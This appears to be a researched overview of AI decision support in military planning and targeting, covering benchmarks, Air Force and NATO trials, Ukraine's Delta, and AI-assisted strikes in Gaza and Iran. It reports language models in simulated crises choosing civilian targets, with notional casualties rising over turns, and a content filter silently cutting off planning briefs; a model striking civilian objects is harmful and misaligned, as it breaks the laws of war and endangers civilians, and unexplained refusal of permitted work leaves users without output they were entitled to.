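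Experts often disagree even when they mark the same work against the same checklist. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four qualified planners judged whether briefs written by language models met particular requirements. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement.

Researchers therefore use a measurable substitute for a plan's quality, such as its score in a computer game.

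### A river crossing in StarCraft II

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested the Army Research Laboratory's planning tool in a militarised version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The tool ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its task resembled the bridge example. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

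Goecks and Waytowich gave the model the mission, the coordinates of the bridges, the type and position of every unit, and a few lines of doctrine. Within seconds it produced a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each unit. The command was either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy. A person could look at the plan on a map and ask for changes. The game then simulated the plan, adding 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracting 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across. Each version of the tool produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times.

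The model revised its plans using the same two human comments each time, not the game scores. The first comment told both air units to attack the enemy's air unit. The second sent the scout alone to one bridge and split the ground force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. The second comment is most of a plan in itself, so the person who wrote it deserves credit for some of the improvement that followed. Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

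With comments, the best version scored an average of 3.4% below a human expert and lost more units. The comparison was unfair to the model, because the expert steered units with a mouse throughout the battle while the model gave each unit one order at the start. But the enemy was easy to plan against, since most of its units waited in fixed positions. The scoring also lets one destroyed enemy unit fully offset one lost friendly unit, which many commanders would not accept.

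### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force compares software with people in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Companies and a military team build tools for one step of battle planning, and crews from the Air Force and its allies try them. The first experiment took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning in that experiment seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

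Later experiments produced more detailed figures. The DASH 2 figures come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* and from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the figures for DASH 3. A follow-up called MASH linked several tools, and Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) quotes one officer's estimate of the gain.

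| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Software "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action, with routes, fuel and supporting units | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
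| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning steps in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figure |

In DASH 2 the software was about 400 times faster per option. Claude said that not all of its options would work, and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Its accuracy could still have been "on par" with people's if the crews also made many mistakes, but neither account gives the crews' error rate. The volume of options is also a problem, because no crew has time to look for the bad ones. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time before a possible fix. At that rate, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid.

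The DASH 3 result is the most impressive, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved electronic warfare and a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, much of which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form its software could use, which somebody in a real headquarters would have to do before the software could help.

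The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores, so the comparison is between the best tool and the typical human. Staff added the weather by hand because the simulation could not handle it properly. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. Henley mentions precautions against language models' errors but does not specify which tools used such models, so DASH 3 may provide little evidence about language models in particular.

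Still, unfamiliar problems and tired people are normal in war, so the crews' 48% may be a fair warning of how staffs would perform there. DASH 3 is good evidence that software with clean data can beat an unprepared crew at a narrow task.

The MASH estimate is weaker because the officer compared his team's work with what it had done a week earlier, and the team had had that week to practise. In the next DASH, which Henley describes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the organisers switched to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". These are closer to what a commander faces but harder to mark, and the official account gives no speed or validity figures.

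### Six officers and three models

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, a preprint posted in October 2025, compared three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1) with six officers, who ranged from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years' service. The models and the officers analysed the same ten battles. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models could not recall what had happened, and none of the models recognised a battle.

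The participants assessed both sides' forces, traced the likely effects of their moves and predicted the winner. The researchers compared their answers with 300 facts about the battles. Precision is the share of a participant's statements that were right, and recall is the share of the facts that the participant mentioned. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

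| Participant | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best officer, a captain | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.893 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.874 |
| o3 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.865 |
| Lowest-scoring officer, a second lieutenant | 0.913 | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.806 |

Claude took about 56 seconds per battle, while the second lieutenants took about two hours and 40 minutes. The officers understood terrain better than Claude did, which fits Colonel Bell's complaint that language models do not grasp three-dimensional space. But the researchers rated Claude higher at tracing how one event leads to another.

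The differences in score are small, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance. They ran each model five times and used the fifth run, which they considered the most coherent, whereas the officers apparently had one attempt. The models and officers all predicted every winner correctly, so that part of the test was too easy to distinguish between them. The scenarios came from a website for miniature wargames, and some of the battles presented as historical never happened, including a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977. A high score on those scenarios means agreement with whoever wrote the game.

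The test also rewards a good description of a battle, and someone can describe a battle well without being able to plan one. A smaller test by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) doesn't measure planning either, because it tests the ability to look things up. Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions on doctrine. A language model running without an internet connection matched their score of eight out of ten, in 7.1 minutes instead of 26.5. Such a model is useful for a headquarters that has lost its network.

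### What models leave out

*MA-Bench* comes closer to staff work and uses much newer models. Three of its four authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning software. Each of 20 models read 10 to 12 documents about an invented crisis and wrote a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. The experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the ten crises. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change that nobody has approved. A good analysis has to point out that the two must stay separate. Another language model, GPT-5.6, marked the analyses, and its verdicts agreed with the planners' about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

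A critical requirement is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a minor one 2. A brief loses 5 or 9 points for each listed mistake, such as treating an uncertain report as fact. Suppose a checklist has two critical requirements, one important and one minor, for a maximum of 25 points. A brief that meets one critical requirement and the important one earns 14. If it also makes a critical mistake, it drops to 5, and its score is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20.

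The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57. It got 62% of the checklist right, counting avoided mistakes as correct. Models did worse the further a requirement went beyond the text.

| What the requirement calls for | Share met, main group of 16 models |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion from several documents | 49% |
| A judgement that no document states | 33% |

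Most failures were omissions. Only 1.6% of the missed requirements involved a clearly wrong or unsupported statement, although the average brief also made about four of the listed mistakes. The models met 72% of requirements about limits on the mission but only 38% of those about upcoming decisions. In the bridge example, such a model would probably report the two-day deadline but might well omit that the commander must choose a new crossing if the defenders blow up the bridge. An officer who checked each sentence of the brief against the division's order would not find that omission.

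The content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief for one crisis and four out of five for another, mid-sentence and without explanation, leaving no finished brief to check in those cases.

The benchmark includes no briefs written by people, so nobody knows whether a real staff would score above 62%. The models also worked alone from a single prompt, whereas the brigade at Fort Polk had officers correct each draft. The models had all the computing power they needed, too. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and reports that the limits of real deployment made their decisions much worse.

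### Two exercises at the Army War College

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises from July 2025 in which people planned with a model. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a war game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits, which the players noticed half an hour into the game. One of them defended the plan anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost the game.

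The other exercise, on 1 July, was for Army officers training as strategists. They had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Afterwards the lead facilitator said that students had stopped mentioning Taiwan in this exercise since it had faded from the news. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or any of Donovan's output.

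Wilcox and Metcalf argue that a model trained on existing text is by design unable to reason abductively, by which they mean reasoning about problems without precedent. Abduction usually means working back from a surprising fact to the best explanation for it. For example, if the guns behind a river fall silent, an intelligence officer might infer that they are short of shells, or that the enemy is saving them for the crossing.

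The Taiwan exercise is poor evidence that language models cannot reason abductively. Taiwan comes up constantly in writing about China and the United States, so a model that merely repeated familiar patterns should have been quite likely to mention it. Perhaps nobody asked the model what the scenario had left out. The students also missed Taiwan, and that does not show that people cannot reason abductively.

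*MA-Bench* offers a better test of the claim that models cannot go beyond what they are given. The models it tested met a third of the requirements that no document stated, so the claim is too strong. But they were consistently weaker on these requirements than on the others, which supports a milder version of the claim. Experts had also foreseen the judgements involved, so the benchmark tests inference more than originality.

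Wilcox and Metcalf call both cases anecdotal. GPT-4o's successors are far more capable, so the first plan's neglect of resources may be weak evidence about current software. The player's reply is more worrying, because it came after the team had found the flaw. A better model would make fewer such errors, but its users might become more willing to defend the ones that remain.

### Civilian targets

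A plan can work and still break the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for the warring states, choosing from a list of actions over many turns. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and assigned each strike a notional number of civilian casualties.

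All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 0.90 times. Across the models, average notional casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that behaves acceptably in a short test may therefore do worse in a long crisis. Drinkall concludes that when a force chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept.

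The models had no lawyer or staff to overrule them, and no officers played the same crises for comparison. Drinkall used ordinary commercial models and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

### Thunderforge and the missing evaluations

Drinkall also describes Thunderforge, one of the Pentagon's most ambitious attempts to put language models into planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, chose a team for the project that included Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge is meant to draft operations plans and war-game courses of action automatically, first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

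Scale AI says its product Thunderforge makes planning 36% faster, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an evaluation that supports this claim. The figure's meaning depends on which steps the company timed and whether it counted the hours officers spent checking the drafts. A plan produced faster may also be worse, as some of the options in DASH 2 were.

Park, Shim and Kim, who work in South Korean defence and university research, blame military secrecy and companies' commercial interests for the shortage of public evaluations of such systems (*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, 2026). Secrecy is reasonable for the plans, but the Pentagon could publish error rates from invented scenarios, as *MA-Bench* does, without revealing where any unit will go.

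## How far have NATO, Ukraine and China gone?

The US military adopted Maven because a determined general wanted it, company engineers improved it while working alongside soldiers, and targeting was a clear first use for it. Other armed forces may have adopted AI differently. NATO bought the same software, and Ukraine built its own system during a war. China has produced a good deal of research, but there is little public evidence that it uses such systems.

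### How NATO bought Maven in six months

On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase of a NATO version of Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement. RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) quotes one of the think tank's analysts, who called that speed "insane by defence standards". Military software usually takes years to buy, certify and install, and by then it is often out of date.

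A small group at SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations in Belgium, had worked towards the purchase for about a year, often as volunteers. The group became Task Force Maven. Three of its members, Arnel David, Dilan Koç and Amanda Gustave, describe a "digital insurgency" in Wavell Room's *Making NATO More Agile and Lethal*, though they insist that every step followed NATO's established procedures. They credit their persistence for the purchase's speed, noting that earlier purchases took up to two decades. But American headquarters had already been using Maven for years, so NATO did not have to develop a system from scratch.

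NATO then introduced Maven one headquarters at a time. Staffs first used it in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence in May 2025. David, a US Army colonel who directs the task force, expected the later exercise Steadfast Duel to be Maven's first real test, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint force command in Norfolk, told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that his headquarters would receive Maven in April or May. He said NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding" what the system could do.

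### What NATO has declared and what it has tested

NATO says Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026) reported this on 12 August. The NCIA confirmed in a letter that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and a separate board cleared it for NATO's classified network. Neither step measured whether staffs make better decisions with the system.

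The exercise behind the declaration, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, involved about 8,000 people and lasted nine days, ending on 13 May. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports that nearly 550 staff at the centre, in Stavanger, Norway, used Maven to deliver the exercise. The centre designs and directs such exercises, and its commander said the test covered "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". The 550 were therefore mostly running the simulated war, like the American instructors who had a language model play a corps. The headquarters taking part also used Maven, but NATO has not published how many of their officers used it, how fast they worked or how many mistakes they made.

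The task force had eight members by the time of the June declaration and plans to double in size. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that the system has more than 10,000 users. Palantir's engineers supply the software, and NATO staff build applications on it. David counted just under 50 applications in a June speech. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that David claimed more than 50 in a later post.

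*Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), written by SHAPE's chief data officer, describes two staff tasks. One is working out the enemy's order of battle, which is the set of units the enemy has and how they fit together. Analysts used to do this by reading intelligence reports, which took too long. Software now picks out people, places and equipment from the reports, suggests how they are related, and links them in a network that war-gaming tools can use.

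The other task is checking whether the alliance has the forces to carry out a plan. Suppose a plan needs three tank battalions from three countries. One country reports its fuel in litres, another in gallons, and the third has listed the same trucks twice under different names. The software converts the units, flags the duplicates and shows the result on a dashboard that officers can query through a language model. If a figure is missing, a model can also estimate it from past patterns. This may be useful, but a commander could count on fuel that nobody has reported unless the dashboard clearly marks the estimate. Gustave gives no error rates for either task.

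An alliance also has to respect its members' limits on the use of their information. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that a country may supply images on condition that nobody uses them for targeting. Maven can attach this condition to an image and keep the image out of the targeting screens. If someone has entered the condition correctly, this is safer than relying on a tired officer to remember it.

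### The "frozen middle"

David told Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* in November 2026 that NATO's senior commanders, "all the admirals and generals and air marshals", understood the need for Maven. He said the resistance came from "the frozen middle; my peers", who preferred to stick with PowerPoint. He called their attitude dangerous but understandable.

David directs the programme, so he can easily see who resists it, but he is not a neutral judge of their reasons. He gives no figures on use by rank. A colonel who keeps the slides may dislike change, or may have found that the slides contain something the system lacks. Operators at the XVIII Airborne Corps had good reasons for switching off algorithms that were losing accuracy. Middle-ranking officers also run the sections that have to produce tomorrow's briefing, so they face most of the consequences if a new system fails.

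### Political obstacles to coalition use

In CSET's *Coalition Operations* (September 2026), Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn examine four uses of AI decision support among allies: building a shared picture of the battlefield, choosing targets together, deciding what information each partner may see, and translating. They find that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Countries restrict what they share, follow different security standards, and do not fully trust one another or the technology. Some coalitions have tracked national restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets".

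NATO approved Maven unusually quickly. Its system received initial security accreditation after six months and full approval after a year, whereas accreditation can take 18 months on American networks. CSET considers NATO to be in a uniquely strong position, so a coalition assembled for one crisis, without a permanent headquarters, would probably find adoption harder.

The dispute over American suppliers may be harder to settle. SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that the Dutch House of Representatives wants an alternative to Palantir within two years. France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in June. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. CSET says the US government's actions against Anthropic have made allies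 less sure they can rely on American companies.

David blames misinformation for much of the criticism. He says NATO has full sovereignty over its Maven because it owns the data, keeps them on its own servers and controls every update. This is a good answer to the fear that Palantir could take NATO's data, but it does not settle who would write the next version if the company or the US government withdrew. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States. NATO has made a start, since its Maven runs a model from the French company Mistral as well as one from Meta. But if France and others adopt rival systems, the alliance will again have to connect separately built software.

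### Delta began with volunteers

Ukraine's Delta is a digital map of the war that soldiers can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. It combines typed reports with data from drones, radars, trackers and satellites, and shows both friendly and enemy positions. Lieutenant Colonel Yelyzaveta Boiko, who works on the system, described it to NATO Allied Command Transformation as "Google for military", because one login opens many tools. When a drone operator sees a gun behind a river and marks its coordinates, other units can see it on their own maps.

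Delta came from Aerorozvidka, a group of technology volunteers. CEPA's *The Heart of War* dates its early version to 2015, the year after Russia first attacked Ukraine. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* attributes the initial version to military unit A2724, which some of the volunteers formed after joining the armed forces in 2016. The army later disbanded the unit, and its work passed to an innovation centre that the defence ministry launched in 2021. The centre now operates much like a medium-sized software company. Delta has 11 modules.

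Delta's designers had to allow for an army made up largely of mobilised civilians, with an average age of about 40, many of whom have little experience of digital systems. Frag Out! Magazine credits the centre with providing extensive technical support and making quick changes in response to soldiers' complaints. The XVIII Airborne Corps improved Maven in a similar way, but between exercises, while Delta's developers were getting complaints from people at the front.

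Soldiers also kept using other programs. Kropyva, another mapping system, first became popular with artillery units. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* cites a defence ministry survey that placed Kropyva and Delta among the three most widely used combat systems. The two systems exchange data, so a battery can keep using the program it knows without losing the shared picture.

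Ukrainian forces used Delta in the defence of Kyiv in 2022 and the recapture of Kherson, well before its formal approval. In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, announced a decree to introduce it at every level of the armed forces. Two paper forms for reporting drone missions remained in use until early 2026, when a new module, Mission Control, replaced them. It gives commanders from company level to the General Staff a summary of mission results.

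In August 2025 Shmyhal said Delta helped to target more than 2,000 enemy assets a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. After the new module arrived, the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gave a daily figure more than three times as high. Ukraine may well be hitting more targets, but drone units now also enter their results directly, so some of the increase could come from better records. Neither figure shows how many of the strikes depended on AI.

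Most of what made Delta useful did not require AI. As late as November 2024, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) described the country's military AI as experimental and mostly confined to supporting functions. Delta has since gained Avengers, a tool that searches drone video for enemy equipment. Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry showcases DELTA system and AI platform Avengers* reports that it detects 70% of the equipment and takes 2.2 seconds to identify a target, but gives no figure for false alarms.

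Ukraine's allies now want to learn from the system. In the 2025 naval exercise REPMUS, one of the two teams used Delta to coordinate drones from several NATO countries. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain signed an AI agreement with Ukraine in August 2026 and is considering using Ukrainian battlefield data in its own decision support. Such data could help with the problem the Americans had in 2022, when their algorithms had never been trained on snow or Russian tanks.

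### China's AI commander

In China's best-known experiment, the Joint Operations College of its National Defence University has created a virtual AI commander that plays the part of a real Chinese commander in simulated exercises. This reverses the usual roles, because officers submit plans and options and the software approves them or makes the decision. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, bases its description of the experiment on another Indian institute's commentary. It does not explain how the virtual commander works, whether it uses a language model, or how good its decisions are.

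An exercise can need a substitute for a senior commander when no suitable general is free, so the experiment does not show that China intends to let software command troops. Student officers who train under one artificial commander may still learn to write the kind of plans it approves.

Published research shows what Chinese military scientists are trying to do. Six researchers, two of them from the Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They built it on an early version of Llama, the family of Meta models that NATO also uses in Maven. Another team, at the army's Information Engineering University, is reportedly using Chinese commercial models to predict how enemy soldiers will behave. In October 2024 a Chinese ordnance research academy applied for a patent on a way to train a language model on five kinds of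 intelligence, but a patent application does not require a working system.

MP-IDSA cites no Chinese procurement notices, which would be stronger evidence because they show what an armed force is prepared to pay for. Most of its examples of actual use have little to do with command. China has reportedly introduced models from the company DeepSeek in military hospitals and training programmes. Reports that the armed forces are testing language models to speed up strikes rely on Chinese sources' claims about what the models can do, without a demonstration in a working headquarters. The survey's latest sources date from September 2025, and China keeps much of its military work secret, so its headquarters may be further ahead than this evidence suggests.

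### Who pushed, and what got in the way

| | Who pushed adoption | First task | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A small Pentagon team and a corps commander, later the Pentagon's leaders | Labelling drone video, then targeting | Access to data, computing power |
| NATO | A small task force, with support from senior commanders | Intelligence, targeting and planning, bought as one package | Habits in the middle ranks, limits on sharing, distrust of American suppliers |
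| Ukraine | Volunteers, then the defence ministry | A shared map of friendly and enemy positions | Late formal approval, paper reports |
| China | Military colleges and research institutes | Simulated command and intelligence research | Not publicly known |

NATO is a weaker test of the American pattern than it first appears, because it bought an American product and an American colonel led its introduction. Its adoption of Maven shows that the system can spread through an alliance quickly, but not that the allies would have built something similar themselves. Ukraine built its own system, Delta, without a sponsor like Kurilla at the start. Like the Maven team, Delta's developers stayed close to the soldiers who used the software. Both systems became useful largely by putting scattered reports on one map.

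## What have the wars in Gaza and Iran shown about speed and error?

Israel used AI to choose targets on a large scale in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did so in Iran from 28 February 2026. Both campaigns were unusually fast and led to reports of deadly mistakes. Both militaries have kept most of the records secret, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

### What the Gospel and Lavender were reported to do

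The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while Lavender rates people. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described both systems in articles published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language website Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. The Israeli military has acknowledged the Gospel, and said on its website in November 2023 that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly and passed its recommendations to an analyst, who was supposed to reach the same result independently.

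Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke to Abraham anonymously. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software learned what known members had in common, then looked for the same features in everyone else. Innocent people can share those features, and the intelligence officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, people who had the same name as a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to a Hamas member.

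Someone also has to choose the score above which a person counts as a target. A lower threshold produces more names, and probably a larger share of wrong ones. According to the officers, the list reached as many as 37,000 people. They said the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a few hundred names and found about 90% correct. If the rest of the list was equally accurate, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But nobody has published the sample, and the army evidently did not attack everyone on the list.

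One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name and getting through dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. That check could reveal some errors, but not cases where the software had confused one man with another.

### Fifty targets a year, then a hundred a day

The best-known figure for how quickly Israel produces targets comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led its military until January 2023. He told the news site Ynet that year that his staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of May 2021, he said, an AI system produced 100 new ones a day, and Israel attacked half of them.

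Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase, but it compares ordinary years with days of intense fighting. The rate at which Israel struck targets rose roughly fourfold. Abraham cites military figures of between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in the 51-day war of 2014, or a little over 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, Israel struck 15,000, or about 430 a day. Some of that increase must reflect Israel's far more ambitious aims after the Hamas attack of 7 October.

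The Israeli military denied much of Abraham's account of Lavender. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful and meets the military's other rules.

This denial is hard to reconcile with a talk an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The Guardian later obtained a recording. The officer said that when the unit knew only some members of a group, its "data science magic powder" could find the rest, and that the military had used such a tool in 2021. He also insisted that people made the decisions. The talk supports the claim that Israel used software to predict who was a militant, but it does not show how carefully officers checked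 the results after October 2023.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The Gospel recommends targets to analysts | The Israeli military |
| Production rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day | Kochavi, by name |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, about 10% of them wrongly | Anonymous officers |
| Checks took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer |
| Analysts must check every target independently | The Israeli military |

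The officers' testimony deserves some weight because six people with direct experience gave broadly similar accounts. But the 20-second figure is one person's estimate for one stage of the war, and may not apply to other units. The military's reply is also limited, because requiring an independent check does not mean anyone had time to do one.

### The first day in Iran

The American and Israeli attack on Iran began on the morning of 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, came under attack in the first 24 hours. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. They had hit 5,500 of these by 11 March, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). If they hit about 1,000 on the first day, they averaged about 410 a day from then until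 11 March and about 290 a day afterwards.

The first day of the war with Iran is weak evidence of how quickly AI can find a target, because planners had been preparing for it. The Israeli military said Israel and the United States had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. The United States had been drawing up plans and targets for such a war for decades, and planners added hundreds more locations in the last few weeks before it began. A headquarters with such a list can begin very fast even if each entry took days to prepare. AI might have helped more with putting the list in order and matching targets with weapons.

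Central Command has said little about its software. On 11 March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data, which could cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. He said people would always decide what to shoot and when. In these remarks he did not name Maven or Claude, or claim that AI had chosen any target.

The press reported more, mostly from anonymous sources. The Washington Post wrote that Maven had suggested targets during the planning, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two people familiar with the system said that combining it with Claude had sped up the campaign. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role for Claude, which it said worked with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Both accounts may be right,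 because a place of interest can become a target after an officer looks at it. Neither newspaper reported how often officers rejected these suggestions.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Iranian state media had announced at 10.15 that schools would close, and teachers were already phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. A provincial governor said the strike came at about 10.45, but Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, quotes witnesses who said it came at about 11.20. A teacher said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

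The number of dead is also uncertain.

| Who counted | Date | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital | 28 February | At least 108 | No figure |
| Iranian state media | March | 168 in some reports, at least 175 in others | No consistent figure |
| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| US senators, citing reports | 13 July | At least 175 | About 120 |
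| Airwars | June to October | 157 to 168 | 123 |

The prosecutor's figure replaced the earlier official total of 168. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, which may explain why the early counts were too high. Airwars has the most careful count, because its researchers matched names and family relationships across dozens of sources. An older passage on its page still gives a minimum of 152.

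The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since about 2015. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and its play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, but this did not make the school a lawful target.

### Old data and ignored warnings

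The school was on an American target list. One person told The Washington Post that the list identified the building as a factory, while another said there was an arms depot in the same area. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a press report that Central Command officers worked out the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

That agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites, each with a number and an organisation responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Either the agency or Central Command's intelligence section was probably responsible for the school's entry. A person familiar with the process said the number of targets could have overwhelmed the staff.

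A US official says in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike. The discovery was not shared widely enough among the intelligence agencies and military staffs to reach the people who prepared the target.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also weakened a safeguard by cutting the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said the cut stopped the center's work on the no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date. Nobody has shown that the center would have reached this entry in time.

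In the most serious report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

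If this is right, people overruled a computer system that had flagged the data as doubtful. That is almost the opposite of automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much. It would still be a failure of judgement, and a headquarters that measures itself by the number of targets it produces has a strong incentive to overrule such warnings. There should normally be more time to recheck an old entry before a planned opening attack than in the middle of a battle.

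### What the inquiries have found

Cooper ordered an investigation by a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

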